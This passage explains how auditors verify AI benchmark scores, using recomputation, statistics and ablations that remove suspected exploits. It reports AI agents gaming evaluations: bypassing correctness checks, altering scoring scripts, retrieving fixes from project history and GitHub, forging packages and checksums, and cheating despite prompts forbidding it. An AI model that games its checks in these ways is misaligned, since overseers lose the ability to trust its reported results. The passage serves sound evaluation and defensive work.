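| The files contain a stronger model | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Caught |
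| The agent trained the model on the test questions | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated |

Rerunning the script catches little more than typing errors and invented numbers. Rescoring is much more useful if the auditor gets the test questions and the answer key from an independent source. An auditor who takes the questions from the submission will score the same questions, even if the submission left some out. Regenerating the outputs also exposes an agent that tried each question several times and saved only the best answer.

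If the submitted training data contains test questions, a model rebuilt from that data learns them too, so the rebuild does not expose the problem. However, the auditor needs the training data to rebuild the model, and can search it for test questions.

The auditor has to keep using the separate grader at every later level. An auditor who spends ten hours retraining the model and then scores it with the agent's script still cannot detect a loosened scoring rule.

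### Sakana AI's speed-ups outside its own harness

An early public case shows why rerunning the submitter's script is weak evidence. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write CUDA kernels (small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors). Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It also released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could examine and time them.

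Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that third-party analysis failed to verify the speed-ups. By 24 February Sakana had apologised and admitted that its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluation code handled memory. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user who had looked through some of the kernels.

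Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for GPU kernels, describes a trick in which a kernel does nothing but still passes, because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier, correct result. The kernel is very fast because it does no work, and anyone who reran an evaluation with this fault would measure the same speed-up.

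Before the announcement, Sakana caught its system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results, but this did not ensure that the rest were sound.

Later that year, Sakana's researchers measured how much such faults could inflate speed-ups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new kernel-writing system on 200 KernelBench tasks and obtained an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable faults. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

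A few false values can greatly change an average speed-up. If the average is an arithmetic mean over 200 tasks, one kernel wrongly given a speed-up of 100 instead of 1 raises it by about 0.5, so four such kernels could explain the whole drop. The two averages also cover different sets of tasks, and some of the excluded tasks may have had real speed-ups.

KernelBench tested each kernel on a single input configuration. The replacement benchmark from Lange and colleagues uses several input configurations and starting states, and more than one timing method. A kernel that works only under the original test's conditions should therefore fail.

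### What a trusted scorer stops

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested how far a separate grader helps when an agent can edit everything in its workspace. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each run, the agent proposed changes to a folder containing the training script, the evaluation script and the data. The benchmark applied the changes, trained the model and recorded two scores.

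The reported score came from the folder's evaluation script, which the agent might have altered. The trusted score came from running reference scoring code on the trained model. In the conditions that protected scoring, the benchmark kept clean copies of this code outside the folder. It also logged every file that the training process opened and checked whether the evaluation script had changed.

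The researchers first ran scripted attacks that both altered the evaluation script and read the test data during training. They made 120 runs per condition with each of two language models, and the outcome was the same in every run:

| Protection | Altering the evaluation script | Reading test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Trusted scoring only | Blocked | Succeeds |
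| No access to test data in training | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Trusted scoring does not stop leakage because a model trained on the test answers really scores well on the test, so clean scoring code will reproduce the inflated number. Results this uniform show how the defences work, but they don't measure how often agents would attack.

The researchers instructed agents only to improve the score. The agent altered the evaluation script in about half of these runs and never tried to read the test data while training. Trusted scoring eliminated successful tampering. The rate of one half may not be typical of agents, because it pools two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, and one design could account for nearly all the tampering. Both language models, TinyLlama and a Qwen chat model with seven billion parameters, were also far weaker than current ones.

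Atinafu and Cohen classed a difference between the reported and trusted scores as inconclusive unless there was also an altered script or a logged read of test data. This rule was sensible because the scores also differed in some control runs in which the agent changed nothing (7 of 120 with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen). Their detectors never flagged a control run as tampering. But those runs contained no edits, so they did not test how the detectors would treat an agent that honestly fixed a bug in the evaluation script.

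Protection raised the median running time by only about 2 percent in the control runs, but trusted scoring added 25 to 31 percent with active agents. The file log can miss files read by a separate program that the training script starts, and a more capable agent might use that route.

### Rebuilding the records in Parameter Golf

Organisers can feasibly rebuild every submission when they limit the computing needed to build one. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest to train the best small language model. The training code and compressed model together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The score was the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower was better.

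OpenAI's contest terms required entrants to submit their model weights, configuration, code, training log and a script to run it all, so an organiser had everything needed to rebuild a submission. One full training run takes 80 processor-minutes. OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and running the training once for 2,000 of them would take about 2,700 processor-hours.

OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the leaderboard for record scores and checked that each had been a record when it was submitted. It could not inspect every submission by hand, especially on days when hundreds came in, so it built a triage bot on its Codex coding agent to flag submissions for human review.

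Most entrants used coding agents, which made slow checking more harmful. When a submission that broke the rules got an unusually high score, other entrants' agents sometimes copied its invalid method and kept using it. A contest organiser should therefore check the most surprising scores first and label the others as unverified until someone has checked them.

Reproducing a score did not show that its method was valid. An organiser rejected an entry submitted on GitHub (2026), whose score was an average over three random seeds, because the program used a cache of short text sequences and looked ahead at the text it was supposed to predict. All three runs had the same leak, so their agreement was not evidence that the score was valid.

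Maio describes the same problem from an entrant's perspective in *Return to the Competition*. His entry with such a cache reached 0.9642 bits per byte, compared with 1.22 for OpenAI's simple baseline, before the organisers retroactively banned the technique on 27 March.

### How large a discrepancy matters

The acceptable difference between a reported and a recomputed score depends on what the auditor has repeated. Rescoring the same answers with a deterministic grader, one that always gives the same result for the same input, should reproduce the number exactly. On a test of 200 questions, a change from 58 to 57.5 percent means that at least one answer was graded differently. The auditor can find that answer and the cause of the difference, which may be harmless, such as a comma in "1,000". If the grader is a language model whose scores vary, the auditor has to run it several times to learn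 how much variation is normal.

New answers from the same model need not give the same score. Suppose that a submitter reports 60 percent on 500 questions and the auditor gets 56 percent on another 500 of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The 4-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five, so it is no reason to doubt the submitter. With 5,000 questions in each test, the same gap would be about four standard errors and would need an explanation.

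If both runs used the same 500 questions, the auditor can make a much more sensitive comparison by looking only at the questions on which the results differ. Suppose there are 60, with 40 right only in the reported run and 20 right only in the rerun. The net difference is still 20 questions, or 4 points. If the two runs were equally good, each of these 60 correct answers would be equally likely to come from either run, and the standard error of the net difference would be √60, or about 7.7 questions. The gap is now 2.6 standard errors, and one at least that large would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. An auditor should ask for the result on each question as well as the total, because this comparison requires both runs' results question by question.

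Rebuilding an artifact adds random variation from training, which can be larger than the variation from the choice of test questions. Results in PostTrainBench, for example, vary widely between runs. The auditor has to estimate this variation from repeated training runs, because it can't be calculated from the number of test questions.

Parameter Golf's rules applied the same idea. According to a copy of the contest documentation on Mintlify, a new record generally had to improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction loss, and entrants needed enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. That means that if the true improvement were 0.005 nats or less, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

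If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.002 nats between runs, a standard t-test requires an average improvement of about 0.013 nats with three runs, but only about 0.008 nats with five.

Small discrepancies can also be significant together. If an auditor recomputes ten scores from one submitter and all ten come out lower than reported, that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, even if each gap is well within its own margin of error.

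### The best of many honest results

A consistent shortfall of this kind does not prove that anyone cheated, because people tend to report and audit the best results. Suppose 20 teams submit equally good models, and luck alone makes their scores vary, following a normal distribution with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 53.7 percent. A fresh measurement of the same model should give about 50 percent.

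| Equal submissions | Expected lead of the best over the mean, in points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Recomputing a score removes some lucky leads but not others, depending on the source of the luck. If the leader's model happened to sample good answers, regenerating the outputs removes the advantage. If the model happened to suit these particular questions, it will do well on them again, so the auditor needs new ones. A lucky training run may have produced a better model. In that case the score is accurate, but the lead is not due to the training method, and only further training runs can show this.

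Statistical tests do not rule out false records when there are many entrants. If 500 submissions with no real improvement were each tested at p < 0.01, about five would pass as records. If the organisers then tested those five on new runs at the same threshold, the expected number of false records would fall to 0.05. This is a good reason to repeat the runs even when every entrant is honest.

The same arithmetic applies to selective reporting by one team that makes 20 attempts and publishes only the best. The random seed is only one of the things a submitter can choose after seeing the scores, and each choice calls for a different recomputation:

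| Chosen after seeing the scores | What the auditor should recompute |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The average over new seeds that the auditor picks |
| Part of the test | The score on every question |
| Prompt or sampling settings | The score with settings fixed in advance |
| Harness | All the compared systems in one harness |
| Baseline system | The baseline, after as much tuning as the new system had |
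| Benchmark | The results on every benchmark the submitter tried |

Rerunning the submitter's script exposes almost none of these choices, because the script already contains them. Some can also be accidental. Researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own system than the one they compare it with, and may not notice that this has weakened the baseline.

### One model, two harnesses, two scores

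If the harness has changed, a correct rerun can differ from a correct report by far more than chance would explain. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, for one model on the same set of puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar games without instructions and rewards it for solving them in few actions.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

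| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Scores also vary far more with reasoning effort in the Standard harness, where they span 45 points, than in the Provider Adapter harness, where they span about 3.

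OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause two months earlier, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. Preserving its reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

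Neither of Astra's scores is false or evidence of gaming. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent without naming a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent from the Standard harness, as The Next Web itself had done in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8 percent.

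An auditor who runs Astra in the Standard harness and gets 62.7 percent has not refuted the reported 99.9 percent. A reported score can be checked only if it comes with the model version, the harness, the effort setting and the exact test set. Whoever publishes the score should also state who ran the test, because a leaderboard can mix verified and unverified scores. On the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize itself runs only the tests on the semi-private sets of two older benchmarks. The other scores are self-reported on public sets, and ARC Prize checks them only in extraordinary cases.

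### A confirmed value with a reversed score

Even a recomputation from scratch can miss an error in how the score ranks results. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, a preprint by one independent researcher, describes such a case in a research system made up of AI agents. In its autonomous mode, one agent chooses an open mathematical problem and writes the program that will verify solutions. Other agents then search for a solution that beats the published record. Agents had exploited lenient graders four times in earlier work with the system, once by turning the weights of an adding network into constants, so the autonomous mode has a chain of checks:

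1. The agent that writes the verifier also supplies at least four calibration cases with known outcomes. A control program, which the agents cannot edit, runs the verifier on them. Valid cases must get their stated values, and invalid ones must be rejected or score no better than the starting solution.
2. A second agent audits the task. It checks that the record is current and tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier will accept. The control program replays each of these exploits through the verifier, and the task fails if any gets through.
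3. After the search, another agent receives only the problem statement and the best solution. It writes its own checker without ever seeing the verifier, and the control program compares the two results.

In the first of three autonomous runs, the audit caught an error that recomputing the result would not have exposed. The task was to find the largest possible set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits are lost. The first agent took the record from a 2026 paper, which gave 215 words. The auditor found sets of up to 223 words on a public leaderboard, downloaded the largest and verified it. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known set and announced it as a new record, because its count would have been correct even though its baseline was out of date. After the agent corrected the task, the search tied the leaderboard's best at 223 words.

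The control program replayed 65 exploit files across the three runs, and the verifiers rejected all of them. This is reassuring about those 65 exploits, but it is weaker evidence about exploits that the auditing agents did not think of.

The second run concerned sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. For 31 inputs the record was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The system converts each result to a score between 0 and 1 using two endpoints, where the first endpoint gets 1 and the second gets 0. The agent entered 186 and 175 in that order, although it meant the opposite. The score was therefore

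score = (number of comparisons − 175) / 11

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

Every check missed the reversal. The calibration confirmed that the verifier counted comparisons correctly. The auditor assumed that the scale ran the intended way and gave the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this disagreed with the recorded 0.4545 but did not find out why. The blind checker confirmed that the network was valid and had 180 comparisons, but it had no access to the score.

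The error did no harm in this run because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a worse solution. The final check and the report both use the highest-scoring solution, so the new record would have stayed in the archive unreported.

The evidence comes from three runs of one system, and Ganesan has not yet published their full records. But the mistake is easy to make, and Ganesan had made it himself on a chip-design task, where he noticed it before the search began. He proposes that calibration also test whether better solutions get higher scores. Scoring the networks with 186 and 180 comparisons side by side would have revealed the mistake, because the worse network scored higher.

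## Removing a suspected exploit and measuring again

A score can be correct and still depend heavily on an exploit. A de-gaming ablation measures this dependence by removing the suspected exploit and scoring the submission again. The term comes from machine learning, where an ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. If the score hardly changes, it did not depend much on the suspected exploit, so the test can also clear a submission.

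### Rescoring the artifact or rerunning the agent

Suppose the agent with the arithmetic model has this time raised the score from 20 to 60 percent. The auditor notices that the grader gives credit whenever the right number appears anywhere in an answer, and that the new model often lists several candidate numbers. The auditor can remove this exploit in two ways.

If the auditor rescores the finished model with a strict grader that reads only the final number, the score falls to 38 percent. The model is unchanged, so the drop is the part of the submitted score that depended on the loose grader.

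The auditor can instead install the strict grader and give the agent the original model and another ten hours. Suppose the new models average 46 percent over several such runs. This shows what the agent can achieve when the exploit does not exist. The average is higher than 38 percent because the agent spent all its time on arithmetic instead of teaching a model to list numbers. A company needs the 38 percent figure to decide whether to use the submitted model, and the 46 percent figure to decide whether to use the agent for more work of this kind.

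Neither a stricter grader nor the trusted scoring described earlier corrects for answers that an agent has already built into its artifact. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes how agents in one automated research system, AAR, submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and compared the returned scores to learn which label was right. In such a case, the auditor has to test the artifact on new examples or rerun the agents without that score feedback.

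### The share of the gain that survives

The result is easiest to compare across cases as a share of the original improvement:

surviving share = (stripped score − baseline) / (reported score − baseline)

In the example, rescoring gives (38 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 18/40, so 45 percent of the gain survives. With the rerun score of 46 percent, the share is 65 percent. An auditor who publishes a surviving share therefore has to say whether it came from rescoring or rerunning.

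The share becomes unreliable when the reported gain is small. If the agent had reported 23 percent, the gain would be only six of the 200 questions, and a single question would change the share by 17 percentage points. Publishing the scores alone is better in such a case.

The removal may also have cost the model some honest points. A model that works out a sum correctly and then adds a remark containing another number loses credit under the strict grader, although it exploited nothing. To measure this effect, the auditor applies the same removal to an honest reference submission, for instance a model that the company's own engineers trained by ordinary methods. Suppose that it falls from 35 to 33 percent. The auditor then subtracts its loss from the suspect's loss:

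loss due to the exploit = (60 − 38) − (35 − 33) = 20 points

The auditor attributes about 20 of the 22 lost points to the exploit. Adding the other two back gives a corrected score of 40 percent and a surviving share of 50 percent.

This calculation assumes that the removal takes as many honest points from the suspect as from the reference. Economists make the same assumption when they compare a region that changed a law with one that did not. It could fail here if the suspect model writes much longer answers than the reference and so adds more stray numbers. The honest loss might also be proportional to the score. The reference kept 33/35 of its points, so the suspect's honest score before the removal would be 38 × 35/33, or 40.3 percent, and the exploit would account for 19.7 points. The two estimates are close because the reference lost only two points. If it had lost 15, they would differ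 widely, and the auditor would do better to look for a way of removing the exploit that takes away fewer honest points.

An agent's results vary between runs, so if an auditor reruns only the tasks it passed, some will fail by luck even if nothing has changed. The auditor should also rerun the failed tasks and count the changes in both directions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a separate repair of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. After the repairers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Luck can explain only a small part of that difference.

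### Poolside's jump on SWE-bench Pro

Removing one exploit from a real benchmark can expose the next. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Its evaluation team found that a training run for the Laguna M.1 model had jumped 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64 percent. That score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The team suspected an exploit because no other benchmark showed the same jump.

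As in SWE-bench Verified, the tasks come from real software projects, and the test environments still contained the projects' later history, including the fixes. The agent searched the history for words from the task description, found the right entry and displayed it.

The team deleted the later history. It then reviewed runs on several benchmarks and found agents trying to download the projects from GitHub, where most of them are published. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and registries that distribute finished software packages. Some of these attempts failed.

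The case Adams and colleagues describe is good evidence that leaks come in layers. But they do not give the model's score after each repair, so readers cannot calculate how large each layer was or how much of the 20 percent remained. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores only from the repaired environments. Poolside then had an LLM judge and people check those runs, and they found no significant reward hacking.

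Other developers also found that exploits remained after they removed one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of a training environment whose developers had already removed the project history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that recovered the missing code from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source directory.

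For tasks of this kind, a thorough removal comes to roughly these steps:

1. Replace the project's history with a single entry that shows the starting state. If the grader needs the original history, restore it only after the agent has finished.
2. Delete build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source directories.
3. Block network access by default while the agent works, and allow only named addresses.
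4. Take the agent's changes out as a patch, apply the patch to a clean copy of the environment and grade it there.
5. Repeat the tests with an empty patch and the known correct solution.

Shortcuts in these steps can leave an exploit usable. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit unrelated to CAISI, describes moving the history to a hidden folder during the run and blocking five GitHub addresses. These measures stop the obvious commands, but the history is still on the same machine and the model can still reach every other website. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes.

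### The 14-point drop of Claude Opus 4.8

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article by Jain from Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro, at maximum reasoning effort, fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. That is a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16 percent of the original score. The article appears to be the source of the widely repeated claim that the model loses 14 percent on a coding benchmark without internet access. Cursor makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer.

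The phrase "without internet access" is also inaccurate, because the agents could still reach a list of package registries. Jain removed the project history and restricted the network at the same time, so the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes. An LLM reviewer had found that the model looked up the fix online in 57 percent of its original runs and searched the project history for it in 9 percent. The web was therefore probably the more important route, but confirming that would require testing each change separately.

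An agent that does nothing should score zero on these benchmarks, so the baseline is zero and the surviving share is simply the new score divided by the old one. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro it is 84 percent. For Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, it is 72 percent. Jain also tested several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering more programming languages:

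| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 90% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 96% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | over 99% |

Closing the routes reverses the order of the last three models, so Composer, which leads them in the standard harness, comes last in the strict one. The differences between them are small enough that chance may have contributed, but a buyer choosing from the first column could easily have picked the wrong model.

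Opus 4.6 also serves as a rough control. It lost less than one point on either benchmark, so the strict harness does not seem to make the tasks much harder for a model that solves them without looking up the fix. If the restrictions reduced Opus 4.8's legitimate score by about as little, then at least 13 of the 14 points it lost on SWE-bench Pro had come from the routes the harness closed. But a newer model may make more legitimate use of the web than an older one, and the restrictions would then reduce its legitimate score by more.

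The size of the drop depends on the test settings as well as the model. On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest effort settings and 4 to 5 points at the others. Jain also saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

The drop is much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. Jain's reviewer judged that 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. Those solutions account for about 55 of its 87 points, so removing them all would leave a score of about 32 percent. But the model scored 73 percent when it could no longer use the main routes to the fixes. If it still passed all the other tasks it had passed, it also passed roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix, worth about 41 of the 55 points. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a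 frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them, or 68 percent, with GitHub blocked.

So a copied answer is poor evidence that the model could not have solved the task itself. But some of the regained points may also be unearned, because a model can remember a published fix from its training data, and in Jain's test it could still download later versions of some packages, which might contain the fix.

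To measure the effect of an exploit, an ablation must change only the exploit. Comparing scores on the original SWE-bench Pro with scores on Dan and colleagues' revised version doesn't isolate that effect, because they closed the exploit routes but also repaired 391 faulty tasks and dropped 89, which raised scores. In 44 runs on the original version, for example, the grader could not apply its own tests because the agent had edited the same files. Opus 5 passes 99.4 percent of tasks on the revised version with the routes closed.

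### Forbidding an exploit instead of removing it

Many evaluators cannot easily rebuild a test environment, but they can add an instruction against cheating to the prompt. To see how well this works, Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty hacking challenges from Cybench under three prompts. The models had web access throughout. The first prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

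An LLM judge and a pattern-matching program checked all 1,518 run records, and a person settled their remaining disagreements. Kouremetis left out the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt because the model mostly stopped without doing anything.

| Prompt | Runs | Clean passes | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 506 | 132 | 78 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
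| Standard | 483 | 174 | 30 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 506 | 174 | 11 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The other rows suggest that the first row's clean pass rate of 26.1 percent, compared with a pass rate of 41.5 percent, understates the models' real ability. When the prompt forbade cheating, the clean pass rate rose by eight to ten points, so the models could solve some of the challenges for which they had previously looked for an answer. Leaving Grok 4.20 out of the first row too would raise that row's clean pass rate only to 26.9 percent.

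The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 challenges without a warning, 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all cleanly. Its overall pass rate without a warning was therefore a much better guide to what it could do than its clean pass rate without one. This may be partly because Kouremetis defines cheating broadly, including agents that tried to cheat, failed and then solved the challenge properly.

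A prompt is a weak substitute for removing the exploit, because the route stays open and the audit may miss cheating in a pass it labels clean. The challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so models may remember published solutions without searching for them. Each combination of model, challenge and prompt was also run only once, and Kouremetis estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges out of 23 through chance alone. Kouremetis's blog summary claims that the prompts increased cheating in four models, but the paper treats these small increases as indistinguishable from noise.

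The severe prompt may also have discouraged legitimate work. Opus 4.8 had 20 clean passes with the standard prompt and 14 with the severe one. That drop is larger than Kouremetis's margin of four, but one such drop among 22 models could still be due to chance.

The prompts worked much better against web searches than against probing of the test machine. Runs with forbidden searches fell from 161 to 25 between the first prompt and the severe one, while runs with probing rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the machine began to do so under the severe prompt. The net increase of five runs is too small to prove that the prompts made models switch from searching to probing, but an auditor who tracked only web searches would still have overestimated the prompts' benefit.

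Adams and colleagues also tried a warning in the prompt on a version of their model that was especially prone to exploits, and it reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. They think such prompts also let a developer fairly penalise an agent that cheats anyway, because instructions that state plainly what counts as cheating rule out the excuse that the task was unclear.

### When removal takes away something legitimate

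Blocking internet access removes the leaked solution, but also the documentation, software packages and examples that an honest programmer would use. In Adams and colleagues' benchmarks, setting up the agent and grading its work both required GitHub. One task began with the agent having to download a video from YouTube. In another, the agent had to reproduce a program that draws images by tracing light, and it found a similar one online. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important skill in software engineering.

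Jain answers that the evaluator must first decide what the score should measure. If a test is supposed to show how well an agent works with all the resources of a real project, the agent should have web access. Such a test needs problems without published solutions, which is why Cursor prefers to use private projects.

If the problems are already public, the evaluator can still give the agent many legitimate resources by controlling when and how it gets them. Dan and colleagues open the network while the harness sets up each task, close it to everything except the model while the agent works, and open it again for grading. They also added missing facts to the instructions of five tasks, such as the exact version of a package or a warning that there is no network. The known solutions pass all 642 tasks under these conditions, and at least one tested model solves each task, so the restrictions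 have not made any task impossible, though some may have become harder.

Agents can also find another way to cheat when an exploit is blocked. When agents in Dan and colleagues' tests could not download a package, some forged one. Gemini did this on three tasks by editing the shared store of downloaded packages or making up the checksums that identify them, and Opus 5 and Inkling each fabricated a version of a package. All of these solutions passed in the environment where the agent had worked but failed in a clean copy, because the forged files were not part of the submitted patch. Without grading in the clean copy, an auditor would have concluded that closing the network had led the agents to solve these tasks honestly.

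Grading in a clean copy does not remove an imitation of the missing package if the agent put it inside the patch, because the whole patch is applied to the clean copy. Dan and colleagues search the patches separately for such imitations.

### Several exploits at once

When a submission uses more than one exploit, removing them one at a time can give a misleading picture. Suppose that the arithmetic agent also found the solutions to some of the test questions and trained its model on them. The auditor replaces those questions with new ones of the same kind and scores the model under all four combinations:

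| | Leaked questions kept | Leaked questions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Loose grader | 60% | 57% |
| Strict grader | 38% | 29% |

Replacing the leaked questions lowers the score by only 3 points with the loose grader, but by 9 with the strict one. Under the loose grader, the model can get many of the new questions right by listing candidate numbers, so most of the leak's effect doesn't show up in the 3-point drop.

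The order of removal therefore changes how many points each exploit accounts for. If the auditor fixes the grader first, the grader accounts for 22 points and the leak for 9. If the auditor replaces the questions first, the leak accounts for 3 and the grader for 28. The total is 31 points either way. If the auditor needs a single figure for each exploit, a fair choice is the average over the possible orders, which gives 25 points to the grader and 6 to the leak. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

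The most important figure is the score with every suspected exploit removed. Here it is 29 percent, so (29 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 22.5 percent, of the gain survives, before any correction for honest losses. An auditor who knew only about the loose grader would have concluded that 45 percent of the gain survives.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional exploit, so five exploits give 32. Rescoring a model 32 times may be practical, but rerunning an agent that many times often isn't. A smaller design needs only 12 measurements for five exploits: the original score, the score with all exploits removed, the score with each exploit removed alone, and the score with each exploit restored alone. Restoring exploits individually is worth the extra measurements because it reveals exploits that can substitute for each other, which single removals miss.

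### Train-test ablations of machine-discovered algorithms

The same method can separate a real improvement from one that fits only the test, even when nobody has cheated. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used it on algorithms that an AI system had designed. They started from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which learns to play games with hidden information, such as poker, by repeatedly adjusting its strategy. The AI system, AlphaEvolve, had a language model rewrite the algorithm's code again and again, and kept versions that did well on four small training games. This produced a complicated algorithm named VAD-CFR.

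The score was "exploitability", a term from game theory that has nothing to do with exploiting a metric. It measures how much players could gain by abandoning the strategy that the algorithm recommends, so lower is better. Li and colleagues removed parts of VAD-CFR and compared the results on the training games with those on games that had played no part in the search. For each game they calculated

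improvement = log₁₀(exploitability of the full algorithm) − log₁₀(exploitability after the removal)

A value of −1 means the removal made exploitability ten times worse. The table gives averages over the middle half of the games, which limits the influence of extreme cases.

| Removed from VAD-CFR | Training games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of volatility | −0.842 | −0.029 |
| Boosting of recent regrets | −0.954 | −0.204 |
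| Prediction of the opponents' next moves | −7.029 | −0.905 |
| Unequal discounting of old gains and losses | −4.192 | −1.065 |
| Delayed start of averaging | −5.256 | −2.003 |
| All secondary parts together | −0.802 | +0.119 |

Removing volatility tracking made exploitability about seven times worse on the training games but only 7 percent worse on the others. That part of the algorithm had adapted to the games used for scoring. But removing the delayed start made exploitability about 100 times worse even on games outside the search.

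Removing volatility tracking or boosting alone (the first two rows) made the algorithm slightly worse on the other games, but removing all the secondary parts at once (the last row) made it better, with exploitability about 24 percent lower than that of the full algorithm. The secondary parts had become dependent on each other, so removing just one disrupted the others.

Li and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly, and their algorithms involve no chance, so luck within a game cannot explain these differences. But they looked at the results on the other games when deciding which parts to keep. The simplified algorithm's advantage would be more convincing if it held on games that had no influence on that decision.

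An auditor can use this design to check a submission whose method looks suspicious. If removing a component lowers the score on the official test but doesn't change the score on new questions, the component probably exploited something about that test. If removing it lowers both scores by a similar amount, the component improves performance on the task itself.

### Changing the answers or the questions

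Some exploits are in the text of the answers, so the auditor can remove them by editing the answers rather than deleting a file or blocking an address. For example, an LLM judge may give higher marks for confident language and neat headings, and an agent may learn to supply them. The Evaluator Stress Test uses controlled perturbations, which change a feature that should not affect the mark while keeping the content the same, and measures how the mark changes.

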